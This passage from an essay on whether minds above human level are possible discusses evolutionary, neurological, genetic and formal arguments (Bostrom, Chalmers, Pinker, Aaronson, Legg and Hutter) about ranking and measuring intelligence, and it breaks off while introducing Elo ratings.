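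*Plenty of Room Above Us*, a chapter of an online book, therefore calls the human level a narrow and accidental marker rather than a natural plateau. This is plausible, but it doesn't by itself show that a brain free of these limits would be more capable. A larger brain might have more drawbacks without any gain in ability. The evidence from real brains, discussed below, is mixed.

Nick Bostrom makes a different evolutionary argument. In *Science AMA series*, an online question-and-answer session, he said that we are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", and that we filled that role because we got there first. The reasoning is that cultural change is much faster than biological evolution, so a lineage that becomes just clever enough to build a civilisation will do so long before evolution can make it much cleverer.

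Deutsch's account of prehistory is a problem for this argument. If people had the necessary brains for hundreds of thousands of years before they built cities, we can't assume that civilisation began as soon as brains allowed it, and our species might be some way above the minimum. Bostrom's argument also concerns the species as a whole, while the question here is about its ablest members, who are well above the average. And knowing the minimum doesn't show us where the maximum is. The argument does remove one reason for thinking that our species is near the top, which is that we build telescopes and computers. The first species to build them would have done so even if it were near the bottom of the range that can.

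Comparisons between brains and computers look more dramatic. AI Impacts reproduces figures originally from Bostrom. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer's clock can tick two billion times a second, about ten million times as fast. Nerve signals travel at up to a few hundred metres per second, and light in an optical link travels about a million times faster. *Plenty of Room Above Us* uses a lower nerve speed of 75 metres per second, which makes the ratio four million.

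These speeds limit a brain's size as well as its pace. At 75 metres per second, a signal takes two milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres wide. Light travels 600 kilometres in that time, so a light signal could cross a machine that wide as quickly as a nerve signal crosses a brain.

Brains also seem to be far from the physical limit on energy efficiency. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules at body temperature. A brain runs on roughly 20 watts. If its connections pass 10<sup>15</sup> signals a second, which is a generous estimate, each signal uses about seven million times that minimum. The comparison is crude because one signal may do more than erase one bit, but each signal would have to be equivalent to erasing millions of bits for the brain to be near the limit.

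None of these figures measures intelligence. Computers in 2000 had clocks millions of times faster than neurons, but they couldn't hold a conversation. A bad method still gives bad answers on a faster machine. Genewein and colleagues point out that simply giving a brute-force search more computing power fails on almost every realistic problem, even chess, and that breakthroughs have come from searching more cleverly.

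Genewein and colleagues also report an argument by computer scientist Neil Lawrence that some human limitations may be useful. People can take in and express information only slowly, so they have to build compact models of the world and of one another. A machine that can exchange enormous amounts of data might never need such models, and so might not develop them. Genewein and colleagues reply that training on human data seems to give machines at least some grasp of human abstractions, though they don't know whether this is enough.

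The hardware figures still count against the claim that brains are as good as physical law allows, since brains are plainly not at the physical limits of speed, size or energy. Human ability could still be at its limit, but only if none of these resources could improve a mind's work even slightly, which is hard to believe. With more memory, a mathematician could keep a longer proof in view, and with more time she could check it again.

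### Stuck on a hill

A critic can accept that much abler minds are possible and still doubt that any path leads to them from minds like ours. Our design might be a local maximum, meaning that any small change would make it worse even though some very different designs would be abler.

Chalmers thinks this is unlikely to stop progress. Designs can vary in an enormous number of ways, so there are many possible paths upwards. Designers can also leap straight to a promising region they see some distance away, without passing through the designs in between. He allows that some regions may be impossible to reach by either method, but he expects climbing and leaping together to go far beyond ordinary human capacities.

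His point about the number of paths is weaker than it first appears, because evolution doesn't leave a species at a random point on the landscape. If a design can change in 100 independent ways, each with an even chance of being an improvement, the chance that none of them helps is less than one in 10<sup>30</sup>. But species accumulate improvements until none are left, so we should expect old and stable designs to be at the tops of hills, however rare hilltops are.

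A better reply is that evolution selects for leaving more descendants, rather than for intelligence. A slightly larger head might make a person slightly cleverer but also make birth more dangerous, and evolution would then select against it. So a brain can be at a local maximum for reproduction even though many small changes would improve its thinking.

Even if humans are at a local maximum, a greater mind could still be possible, but it would be harder to find, which affects whether people can build one.

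### Bigger brains and abler people

If nothing prevents a mind slightly above human level, we might see signs of that in biology, for example in the number of neurons in the brain. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts neurons by dissolving brain tissue into a uniform soup and counting the cell nuclei in small samples. She and her colleagues found about 86 billion neurons in the human brain, including about 16 billion in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that does much of the planning and reasoning. Those numbers are roughly what we would expect in a primate brain of that size. In this respect humans have a scaled-up primate brain, and nothing in the count suggests that the scaling had to stop with us.

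Other animals show that a bigger brain isn't always a more capable one. In *The Elephant Brain in Numbers* (2014), Herculano-Houzel and colleagues reported that an African elephant's brain had 257 billion neurons, three times the human number. Nearly 98 per cent of them were in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps to control movement, and only 5.6 billion were in the cortex. This suggested that mental ability depends on the number of neurons in the cortex. But Mortensen and colleagues, also in 2014, estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than twice as many as a person. They used a different counting method, so the comparison is somewhat uncertain. If the figure is right, a large number of cortical neurons isn't enough for a mind to outdo ours. It may also need a different arrangement of them, or hands and language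 to make use of them.

People with larger brains score slightly higher on intelligence tests, on average. *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?* (Nave and colleagues, 2019) compared brain scans with scores on a short reasoning test for 13,608 adults in the United Kingdom. The study followed an analysis plan published in advance and adjusted for sex, age, height, social status and ancestry. The correlation was 0.19, so differences in brain volume account for less than 4 per cent of the variation in scores. A 2022 review of 86 studies by Pietschnig and colleagues found a correlation of 0.24.

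This result gives some support to the idea that a slightly larger brain would be slightly more able. But it also weakens the argument from the birth canal. Brain size explains so little of the difference in ability that wider hips would not have done much for the most able people, who are exceptional mostly for other reasons.

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, a long-running American project that the psychologist Julian Stanley began in 1971, provides better evidence about the top of the range. It gave the SAT, a university entrance test, to children of about 12 or 13. The ablest children all score near the maximum on tests designed for their age, but their scores on the harder SAT were more spread out.

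*Creativity and Occupational Accomplishments Among Intellectually Precocious Youths* (Wai, Lubinski and Benbow, 2005) followed 1,975 participants from the top 1 per cent of ability for about 20 years. Even within this group, children with higher scores were more likely to earn doctorates, register patents, receive high incomes and get tenure at leading universities. An earlier paper from the same project, *Top 1 in 10,000* (2001), tracked 320 children with even higher scores, who pursued doctorates at more than 50 times the usual rate.

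Encouragement and interest surely contributed to these careers, and a doctorate is an imperfect sign of ability. Still, differences in ability continued to matter within the top 1 per cent, whereas they should have stopped mattering above some point if human ability had a ceiling in that range. The study can't rule out a ceiling at the level of the few ablest people in history, because it had too few such people to compare.

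More than 100 billion people have been born so far. If another 100 billion are born, their abilities vary in the same way, and no two people tie for first place, then by symmetry there is an even chance that the ablest of all 200 billion will be one of the newcomers. This argument requires only that people can be ranked by intelligence, so it needs no unit of measurement. It does assume that there is no ceiling at which people tie, but if there were one, we should expect several people to share the top place already.

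The physicist Stephen Hsu has used genetics to argue that the ablest humans are far below the upper limit. In *On the Genetic Architecture of Intelligence and Other Quantitative Traits* (2014), he estimated that roughly 10,000 genetic variants account for most of the inherited differences in ability. He also argued that their effects are mostly additive, meaning that each variant raises or lowers ability by about the same amount regardless of which others a person has. In a popular article the same year, he concluded that a person with the favourable version of every variant might be about 100 standard deviations above average. A standard deviation is a measure of spread, and only about one person in 700 is more than three above average.

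We can derive a figure like that by treating each of 10,000 variants as a fair coin toss, with heads for the favourable version. The average person gets 5,000 heads, and the standard deviation is 50. Someone with 10,000 heads would be 5,000 above the average, which is 100 standard deviations.

The extrapolation is doubtful because researchers estimate each variant's effect among people with ordinary mixtures of variants, and nobody has seen what happens when thousands of favourable ones occur together. Some may duplicate each other's effects, and others may be harmful in combination. Height also depends on thousands of variants with mostly additive effects, and its standard deviation is about 7 centimetres. The same calculation for height predicts a person seven metres taller than average, whose bones and heart could not cope.

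Selective breeding sometimes carries a trait well outside its original range. Breeders in Illinois began selecting maize for oil content in 1896, and over about a century they raised it from around 5 per cent to around 20. But we can't infer from maize how much selection could improve the human brain.

A mind slightly abler than any human's would require much less than Hsu's figure does. In the coin model, the luckiest of 100 billion people would be about 6.7 standard deviations above average, with about 5,335 heads and 4,665 tails. Turning one of those tails into a head would be enough to beat the ablest person who has ever lived, while reaching Hsu's figure would require turning all of them into heads and having every effect keep adding up.

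## Can one mind be ranked above another?

The argument assumes that minds can be ranked. Chalmers admits that unless there is such a thing as intelligence and we can compare it between systems, the notion of AI+ "does not even make sense". The assumption could fail in several ways. Perhaps there are many ways to judge a thinker, and none of them should be called "intelligence". Perhaps one of them should be for humans, but it doesn't extend to machines. Or abilities that go together in people might not go together in other systems, so we could infer nothing about a machine's other skills from its skill at one thing.

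### No ladder of minds

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that there is no single scale of intelligence for machines to move up. He says nobody has the evidence to rank eight animals, including a squirrel, a parrot, a gorilla and a blue whale, by intelligence. Animals think in many different ways, each of which needs its own measure. A squirrel can remember for years where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and a pocket calculator does arithmetic better than anyone. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

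His examples support a weaker claim, that we can compare minds on a single task but have no rule for combining those comparisons into an overall ranking. Saying that squirrels beat us at remembering acorns, for instance, already ranks two minds on one task.

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the statistical factor that summarises this tendency *g*, or general intelligence. *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022) contains an exchange in which the psychologist Steven Pinker called the idea of general intelligence in machines meaningless. He would define intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment, so on his view there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. Sarah Constantin, a friend of Aaronson's, pointed out that Pinker himself defends *g*. She asked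 why, if *g* measures something real in people, it should stop making sense beyond the highest value any human has reached.

Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* includes Pinker's answer that *g* is real and useful for studying differences among humans, but "completely irrelevant" to AI. He compares *g* to a consumer magazine's overall rating of cars. Cars with powerful engines often have good sound systems too, but this correlation doesn't explain how engines work or how to build a supervehicle. He adds that in the 1970s a few lines of code could already beat people at some parts of an IQ test, such as recalling strings of digits, but such programs were no help in curing cancer.

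Pinker is right that the argument shouldn't rest on *g*. Human abilities may rise together because they depend on the same brain tissue, and a machine built differently need not show the same pattern. That is a reason to distrust *g* as a measure, but it doesn't make every comparison between a person and a machine meaningless. Pinker makes one himself in his example of digit strings.

He also compared "superintelligence" to "superpower". Anyone can imagine Superman and would recognise him on sight, but no single physiology provides flight, X-ray vision and enormous strength, and no amount of steroids would produce one. Aaronson replied that if we could recognise a thing on sight, the idea of it is coherent, and the remaining question is whether physics allows it. He imagined a nineteenth-century sceptic who heard about a device for talking to friends, playing music, keeping a calendar and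 doing hard sums, and who asked why one machine should do such different things. The sceptic would have been right that each was difficult to achieve, but wrong to think the combination incoherent. In any case, the comparison has little force against a mind slightly above human level, because a slight improvement doesn't require superpowers, just as a sprinter doesn't need them to beat the world record by a hundredth of a second.

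Ranking minds that are better at different tasks requires a rule for combining the tasks. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) describes what writing such a rule would involve. Someone would have to list the kinds of task, decide how much each one matters, score a system on all of them and merge the scores. One rule might give the system an intelligence of 3.56, but they argue that there will always be another that is about as plausible and gives a very different figure. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman ability at some tasks with surprising failures at others. The more uneven a system's abilities are, the more its rank depends on which rule we choose.

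### Ranking without a scale

The argument does not need a rule of this kind. One mind dominates another if it is at least as good at every task and better at one or more. The table shows invented marks out of ten for two people and a machine, added up in two ways.

| Mind | Algebra | Diplomacy | Navigation | Total if algebra counts double | Total if diplomacy counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
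| Ada | 9 | 3 | 5 | 26 | 20 |
| Ben | 4 | 8 | 5 | 21 | 25 |
| Machine | 9 | 4 | 5 | 27 | 22 |

Ranking Ada against Ben requires deciding whether algebra matters more than diplomacy. The machine, however, beats Ada on both totals, and it will beat her on any total that gives every task positive weight, because it equals her at algebra and navigation and is better at diplomacy. Model X and Model Y would give the same ranking for this pair even if they differed on everything else. The marks could also be replaced by rankings on each task, since dominance depends only on who is better at what.

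So "one step above a human" can be defined without any measure of intelligence, as a mind that is better than a given person at one task and equal to them at all others.

Suppose also that no living person dominates Ada. Then no living person can match the machine at every task, because anyone who did would dominate Ada too. In this sense the machine lies outside the human range, although we have no scale on which it scores higher than everyone.

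A critic may still prefer a scale of their own. The argument works with any scale on which getting better at a task always raises the score. Some human scores highest on the critic's scale, and a mind that dominates this person is above human level by the critic's own standard. The argument therefore doesn't need a single correct ranking of minds.

### What the weaker claim loses

The machine in the table dominates Ada but not Ben, who is twice as good as the machine at diplomacy. If Ben is the most able human by your standard, the machine has not reached human level. To rank first by every reasonable standard, a mind would have to be at least as good as the best person in every field, because someone could always choose a standard that gives one field nearly all the weight. In the table, it would need at least 9 for algebra, 8 for diplomacy and 5 for navigation, with a higher score in at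 least one of them.

This is a much larger demand, and AI Impacts warned that no single human brain is evidence that it can be met. Nobody in the table matches both Ada at algebra and Ben at diplomacy. So the argument supports a mind slightly above a particular outstanding person much better than it supports one that beats the best mathematician, the best diplomat and the best navigator at once.

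Being dominated by nobody is also not much of a distinction. Suppose we compare people on 100 tasks, and skill at one is unrelated to skill at another. The chance that a given stranger beats you at all 100 is one in 2<sup>100</sup>, or about one in 10<sup>30</sup>, so even among eight billion people, almost certainly no one dominates you. In reality, people who are good at one task tend to be good at others, which makes dominance more common, but on a long enough list almost everyone will be better than the champions at something. A machine one step above an ordinary person would then also lie outside the human range, so the conclusion is interesting only if the machine is one step above someone exceptional.

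Dominance is enough to make one mind more capable than another, but it isn't necessary. A person doesn't dominate a squirrel, because the squirrel is better at some tasks involving acorns, but almost any sensible way of weighting tasks would put the person far ahead. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow something similar when they say that chess programs are narrower than humans by almost any plausible metric.

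A single weakness is enough to prevent a machine from dominating a human mind. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes how AI models had trouble with a sum about a boy who picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when the problem also mentioned that five of Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average. Their size doesn't change the answer, which is 190. In 2025 researchers at Apple found that every model they tested did substantially worse on problems with distractions like this. A system could surpass most people at mathematics and still fail to dominate a schoolchild who ignored the irrelevant detail. Whether to call such a system more able than the child depends on how much we care about this kind of mistake.

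Finally, the weaker claim would be true whichever task the machine was better at. But Good's intelligence explosion requires a machine that is better at designing machines, so one that scored a mark higher only in diplomacy would not start it.

### No free lunch

Dominance also faces a mathematical objection. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel argued on The Intrinsic Perspective in 2017 that superintelligence is impossible, because whatever improves a mind at some problems makes it worse at others. He drew on the "no free lunch" theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready.

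These theorems concern methods of search. Suppose that each of two boxes either holds a coin or is empty, which makes four possible arrangements. Someone who always opens the left box first will find a coin at the first attempt in two of the four, and so will someone who always opens the right box first. More boxes and cleverer searchers make no difference. If every arrangement counts equally, the boxes you have opened give you no clue about the others. In symbols,

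Σ<sub>f</sub> P(d | f, m, a<sub>1</sub>) = Σ<sub>f</sub> P(d | f, m, a<sub>2</sub>)

Here f is one problem, such as an arrangement of coins, and m is the number of boxes the searcher opens. d is the list of their contents, in the order they were opened, and P is the probability of getting that list. The methods a<sub>1</sub> and a<sub>2</sub> are any two that never open the same box twice. Since the sum covers every possible problem, all such methods do equally well on average, including opening boxes at random.

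If "every task" meant every possible problem of this sort, no search method could dominate another. A dominant method would do better on some problems and worse on none, so its average would be higher, but all search methods have the same average across all these problems. Anyone who wants to use dominance therefore needs a shorter list of tasks.

A good reason to do so is that most arrangements in the sum have no pattern, while the problems people face are full of patterns. Lost keys, for example, are more often in yesterday's coat than on the roof. A searcher who tries the coat first therefore does better in the real world, but would do worse in imaginary worlds where keys are usually on roofs.

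Hoel accepts that the theorems ignore how likely each problem is, and says he doesn't want to rely on them directly. He proposes a looser "no free lunch principle" for evolution, engineering and thought. He illustrates it with an imagined superorganism that is fitter in every environment than whatever lives there now. It would have to withstand more heat than the bacteria of deep-sea vents, multiply faster than other bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas. He says we can define such a creature but couldn't construct it. In a later update he held to the principle but conceded that single AI systems had become good at many tasks, and said he now expected human-equivalent general AI in his lifetime.

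One of his readers replied that no theorem has stopped humans from being better than lizards at a huge variety of problems. The reader added that there may be a boundary where every improvement makes a mind worse at something else, but humans could be a long way from it. This seems right, and the case for a slightly more capable mind is even easier to make. Hoel's superorganism has to beat every specialist at its own speciality, while a mind one step above Ada only has to beat Ada. Trade-offs are also strictest when resources are fixed. A brain of a given size may have to lose some skill at recognising faces to get better at algebra, but a machine's owners can buy it more memory, so it need not lose any skill.

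The principle has more force against a single mind that is best at everything. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that a system with finite energy has less for each task as it takes on more, so specialists should win. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Pinker similarly asks why anyone would want one machine that could both fly us across the Atlantic and do brain surgery. Deutsch answers that washing machines once had custom circuits and now contain general-purpose computers, because those became cheaper. Both men were discussing what is worth building, and neither point shows that a general machine is impossible.

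### Whose tasks count?

Once we shorten the list of tasks, somebody has to choose what goes on it. Chalmers reports that the philosopher Daniel Dennett's only concrete objection to his argument was that any measure of intelligence devised by humans will be too anthropocentric to give a true picture. Chalmers replied that a human-centred measure at least captures something humans care about, so the conclusion would still matter enormously. He added that the argument might also work with a measure that no human devised.

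His first reply is enough here. The question is whether a mind could be more capable than people, and it is reasonable to judge that by the things people try to do. A list that favours human strengths also makes the test harder for a machine.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun said on a podcast in December 2025 that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and that humans only seem general to themselves, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He gave the example of chess, saying that people "suck" at it because they lack the memory to explore enough possible moves. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but argued that a brain can in theory learn anything computable if it has enough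 time, memory and data. He thought it amazing that creatures who evolved to hunt and gather had invented chess at all.

Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues reply in a paper that with finite time and memory, people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. For example, ten yes-or-no facts can combine in 1,024 ways, so there are 2<sup>1,024</sup> possible rules for assigning a yes or no to each combination, a number with 309 digits. Nobody could learn an arbitrary rule of this kind for even a few dozen facts, because there would be no pattern to remember and far too many cases to memorise. They also say that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards.

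The dispute over the word "general" does not weaken the argument, whoever is right. When LeCun says that machines are much better than people at chess, he is ranking them. Goldfeder and colleagues would drop the goal of general intelligence but keep the word "superhuman", meaning that the systems they want would learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do. If human minds are specialised and have large blind spots, there should be many tasks at which another mind could be slightly better.

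### Einstein, a thousand times faster

The clearest case of dominance is a faster copy. A machine that thinks exactly as Ada does but 1 per cent faster can do whatever she can do, waiting when a task requires it, and will meet some deadlines that she would miss. Kelly rejects the ladder of minds, but he puts a faster human mind first on his list of minds that would be superior to us in some way, and calls it the easiest to imagine.

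Aaronson used a more dramatic version against Pinker. He admitted that he had no definition of superintelligence, but offered an example he thought almost everyone would accept. It was an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would say, but thinks a thousand times faster. If it started with the physics Einstein knew in 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. The arithmetic is about right, since a year of Einstein's thinking would take about nine hours and a decade less than four days. In one year, the machine would do as much thinking as Einstein at his peak could do in a thousand years.

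Pinker objected that Einstein was brilliant only at some things, and that not everyone would consider a machine superintelligent for recommending a world government, as Einstein did, even if it took only seconds. He also argued that the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so a search a thousand times faster gets only a little further. If each additional symbol doubles the number of candidates, for example, the faster search can cover theories about ten symbols longer. His third objection was that science depends on experiments, and thinking faster does not make them finish sooner.

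Aaronson objected to the point about search because the simulated Einstein would already be as good as the real one at finding shortcuts through the space of theories before anyone sped him up. On experiments, the commenter Mateus Araújo observed that the physics behind special relativity was in place by 1862, so a fast enough thinker might have found the theory 43 years earlier without new data.

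The computer scientist Ernest Davis imagined a mediocre scientist of 1910, one who rejected relativity, atoms and Darwinian evolution, thinking a thousand times faster. Davis expected him to produce thousands of mediocre papers and no great breakthroughs. He concluded that speed has little to do with genius, and that nobody can be confident how much more a faster Einstein would have discovered after general relativity. New Savanna supports him with an analogy. Robots that find diamonds a thousand times as fast as human miners will find none if they dig where there are none, and after general relativity Einstein may have been looking in the wrong place.

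*Einstein-Years*, by a physicist who writes as 4 gravitons, uses Einstein's 76-year life as evidence of what a thousand years of Einstein would achieve. For decades after general relativity, Einstein worked towards a unified theory of physics and, as far as the writer knows, made no useful progress. The writer attributes this to Einstein running out of problems that suited his background and interests, rather than to old age. On this view, Einstein would probably run out of such problems even if he lived a thousand years, but a simulated population of scientists would not, because new geniuses would keep appearing.

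Davis and the physicist give good reasons to doubt that a thousandfold gain in speed brings a thousandfold gain in discovery, but they don't show that the faster mind is no better. Davis's scientist remains far below Einstein, but he dominates his former self, just as the faster Einstein dominates the historical one. Finding relativity in a week rather than a decade is an improvement even if no further discoveries follow.

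A copy of a human mind running a thousand times faster than the original would experience an hour's conversation with an ordinary person as lasting about six weeks. It might not stay sane under those conditions, and then it would be worse at diplomacy than the original. So the copy clearly dominates the original only if it can also slow down.

Chalmers would not call any of these machines AI+, since he stipulates that extra speed alone is not extra intelligence. Yet in his reply to critics he describes the being that does the Manhattan Project's work in one second as "many levels beyond us", with a gap at least as wide as that between a human and a dog. To do five years of work in one second, even a single worker would have to run about 158 million times faster, and the project had hundreds of workers. Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode* (2012) tries to separate an explosion of speed from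 an explosion of intelligence, and Chalmers agreed with Hutter that the boundary is hard to draw. Chalmers suggested distinguishing faster processing from better algorithms, and then deciding which of them to call intelligence.

Whether a faster copy of a mind counts as abler depends on whether we include deadlines in the tasks. The copy is no better than the original at "prove this theorem", but it may succeed where the original fails at "prove this theorem by Friday". Human beings die, so every task they attempt has some deadline, and it seems artificial to ignore this when we ask who is abler. But a reader who agrees with Chalmers can still accept the rest of the argument by imagining a different improvement, such as fewer mistakes.

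### Does a company count?

If a simulated population of physicists would count as a greater mind, the real one seems to count too. A partnership in which Ada did the algebra and Ben the diplomacy would have marks of 9, 8 and 5, so it would dominate both of them. In the discussion after Aaronson's debate, the writer J. Storrs Hall made the same point about Google, which can already perform intellectual feats that no person can.

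Groups don't outperform their members at everything. A committee may take a week over a decision that one person could make in a minute, and some ideas may come only to someone who knows all the relevant information. Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten argued about whether groups of AIs would have the same limits. One suggested that thousands of copies of a clever machine would merely recreate a team, with its well-known communication problems. Another expected copies to communicate better and have similar goals, and added that corporations and nations already achieve things that individuals can't.

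*Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* (2026) argues that human intelligence is mainly social and collective, so comparing a machine with an isolated person leaves out something essential. If a company is a mind, then people have already built minds abler than any person, and the claim that nobody has observed one is false. The human level would then have to be the level of the best human organisation, or of humanity as a whole, and we would have to ask again whether anything could exceed it.

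It is simpler to compare one person with one machine, but we then need to know what makes a machine one mind. Software isn't divided into separate brains as people are. A fast computer can simulate a hundred people by working on each in turn, or use the same capacity to run one person a hundred times faster. Whether we call the first case one mind or a hundred makes no difference to what the computer gets done. Aaronson said that he cared less about the definition of superintelligence than about what happens when a billion processes, each with the insight of a great mathematician, can work at superhuman speed and talk to one another. That is sensible for practical purposes, but it leaves open whether any single process is above human level.

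### Two formal answers

Any general measure must weight tasks, and Legg and Hutter's measure does so by simplicity. They call it universal intelligence and define it as

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V(μ, π)

- π is the agent, described only by what it does in response to what it has observed so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze, that responds to the agent's actions and gives it rewards.
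- E is the set of all environments that a computer could produce, with total rewards that never exceed 1.
- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in the environment μ.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment: the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.

The measure weights each environment μ by 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup>, where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. An environment that needs a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Because these weights differ, the measure avoids the no free lunch theorems, which give all problems equal weight.

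But the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, so somebody has to choose a reference machine. Suppose that one agent does perfectly in environment X and earns nothing in Y, while another does the opposite, and ignore all other environments. If X takes 10 bits on the reference machine and Y takes 20, the first agent scores 1,024 times as much as the second. On another machine that has the rules of Y built in, the lengths might be swapped, and the second agent would win by the same margin. For any two universal machines there is a limit to how much the lengths can differ, because each can run a program that imitates the other. But a strange enough machine can make this limit as large as you like. So Legg and Hutter have reduced the choice of weights to the choice of a reference machine, which can still reverse a ranking.

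If one agent dominates another, doing at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, it scores higher on every reference machine, because each machine gives every environment a weight above zero. The measure ignores speed, because the environment waits for the agent to act. A faster copy of Ada would therefore get the same score as Ada, as Chalmers's stipulation requires.

The measure is of little use for ranking real minds. No program can compute K(μ) for every environment, and Legg and Hutter themselves admit, as Goldfeder and colleagues note, that turning their definition into a test faces practical obstacles. Hoel thinks every human, Einstein included, would score badly because people are hopeless at most possible problems, such as finding two pixels of the same colour on a television screen. If he is right, a mind could score far above us on this scale, though much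 of the difference may come from skills that nobody wants.

Chalmers goes the other way and removes intelligence from his argument. He replaces it with two capacities, G and H. G is something that helps a system to create systems with more G, and his example is programming ability. H is a capacity that we care about for its own sake, such as some kind of reasoning. He then needs to assume two things:

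1. G is self-amplifying. Write G′(x) for the highest value of G in any system that x could create. People must be able to create a system with more G than they have, so that G′(us) > G(us). Among the systems that follow, more G must also bring at least a proportionate increase in G′: if a has more G than b, then G′(a)/G′(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b).
2. G loosely tracks H. However high a value of H you name, there is some level of G that guarantees it.

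Suppose we score 100 for programming and can create a machine that scores 110. That machine has 1.1 times our G, so it can create one that scores at least 1.1 × 110 = 121. If every machine creates the best successor it can, the score will grow a hundredfold in 49 generations, and H will rise with it.

Rationally Speaking (2009), a philosophy blog, scorned an early version of this idea after a talk by Chalmers, complaining that he had tied an unspecified quantity to unspecified capacities by an unspecified mathematical function. The published version answers part of the complaint by supplying the definitions and a plausible example, but it doesn't show that programming ability, or anything else, satisfies the two conditions. Chalmers says it is an open question how far different capacities correlate, and that a measure might correlate with skill at calculation but not with wisdom. He adds,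 however, that G need not produce H directly. For example, a better designer may be no happier than a worse one, but may be better at designing happy systems.

For a given capacity, a mind slightly above human level only has to have more of it than the ablest human. In programming, for example, it only has to program better than the best programmer. Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion requires much more, because it depends on ratios between the capacities of different systems. To say that one system has 1.1 times the programming ability of another, we would need to know what zero programming ability is and what counts as one unit of it, and ranking programmers from worst to best doesn't establish either.

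## What is one unit of intelligence, and do the units add up?

Numbers don't always mean as much as they appear to. In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified measurement scales by how much information their numbers carry, and his system is still the usual one.

An ordinal scale gives only the order of things. The Mohs scale of hardness runs from talc at 1 to diamond at 10, and each mineral scratches those below it. Diamond is one step above corundum, which is one step above topaz, but in laboratory tests the gap between diamond and corundum is several times as large as the gap between corundum and topaz. On an interval scale, equal differences mean equal amounts. Going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as much warming as going from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero is arbitrary. A ratio scale, such as mass in kilograms, has a true zero, so one amount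 can be twice another.

The three scales differ in how you can change the numbers without losing information. On an ordinal scale, you can change them in any way that keeps their order. On an interval scale, you can change only the zero and the unit (x becomes ax + b, with a above zero), and on a ratio scale, only the unit (x becomes ax).

Three claims about greater minds need different amounts of this.

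| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| A mind above human level is possible | An order |
| A mind slightly above human level is possible | An order, distances, and no gap just above us |
| Many small steps lead far above us | All of that, a minimum size for each step, and every step being possible |

Here are four minds with invented scores. Scale B is the logarithm of scale A, and scale C just counts places from the bottom.

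| Mind | Scale A | Scale B | Scale C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Chimpanzee | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Ablest human | 100 | 2 | 3 |
| Machine | 110 | 2.04 | 4 |

The machine ranks highest on all three scales. On scale A, its lead over the most capable human is a ninth of the human's lead over the chimpanzee. On scale B it is about a twenty-fourth, and on scale C the two leads are equal. If we know only the order, we can't tell which scale is right, so we can't tell whether the machine is slightly or enormously more capable than we are.

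Brock (2026) complains in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts. He may be right, but the claim that a higher mind is possible doesn't rely on that assumption. We can even define "slightly higher" without a unit of intelligence by using units from particular tasks. If a mind makes 1 per cent fewer mistakes in algebra than Ada and matches her at everything else, it is slightly above her, and we can show this by counting mistakes. But we can't add that 1 per cent to a gain in diplomacy and call the sum a distance between minds. Anyone arguing for a mind far above human level needs such a sum, and several existing measures look as if they might provide one.

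### IQ points

To set the scale for an IQ test, psychologists give the test to a sample of people, rank the raw scores, and fit the ranks to a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. An IQ score therefore expresses a person's rank, and a score of 115 means that the person did better than about 84 per cent of people.

An IQ of 200 is (200 − 100) / 15 = 6.67 standard deviations above average, which on a bell curve is about one person in 76 billion. Only about eight billion people are alive, so we should expect none of them to score that high. This follows from the size of the population and isn't evidence of a limit on what minds can do. If everyone on Earth took a perfect test, the person in first place would score about 195, and she would still score 195 if she were twice as quick, because the score depends only on her rank. Real tests have a much lower maximum,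 since a sample of 2,000 people can support ranks only up to about one in 2,000, or an IQ of 149.

IQ points show how a person ranks against others, not how much intelligence they have, but it is easy to treat them like centimetres. Average performance on IQ tests rose by about three points a decade during much of the twentieth century, which psychologists call the Flynn effect. Commenting on Chalmers's paper, the economist Robin Hanson cited this rise as one source of growth that could eventually lead to superintelligence without AI. Chalmers answered that it would bring perhaps 90 points in 300 years, enough for the level of AI+ but not for AI++. The average person would then score 190 by today's standards, a score that about one person in a billion reaches now. But the 90 points don't measure how much more that person could do than we can.

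A machine that outperformed everybody would have no IQ at all, since it would have no rank among people except "above them".

### Elo points

Chess players have a better unit. The physicist Arpad Elo devised a rating system in which the difference between two ratings predicts the result. Counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, player A's expected score against player B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(R<sub>B</sub> − R<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>)

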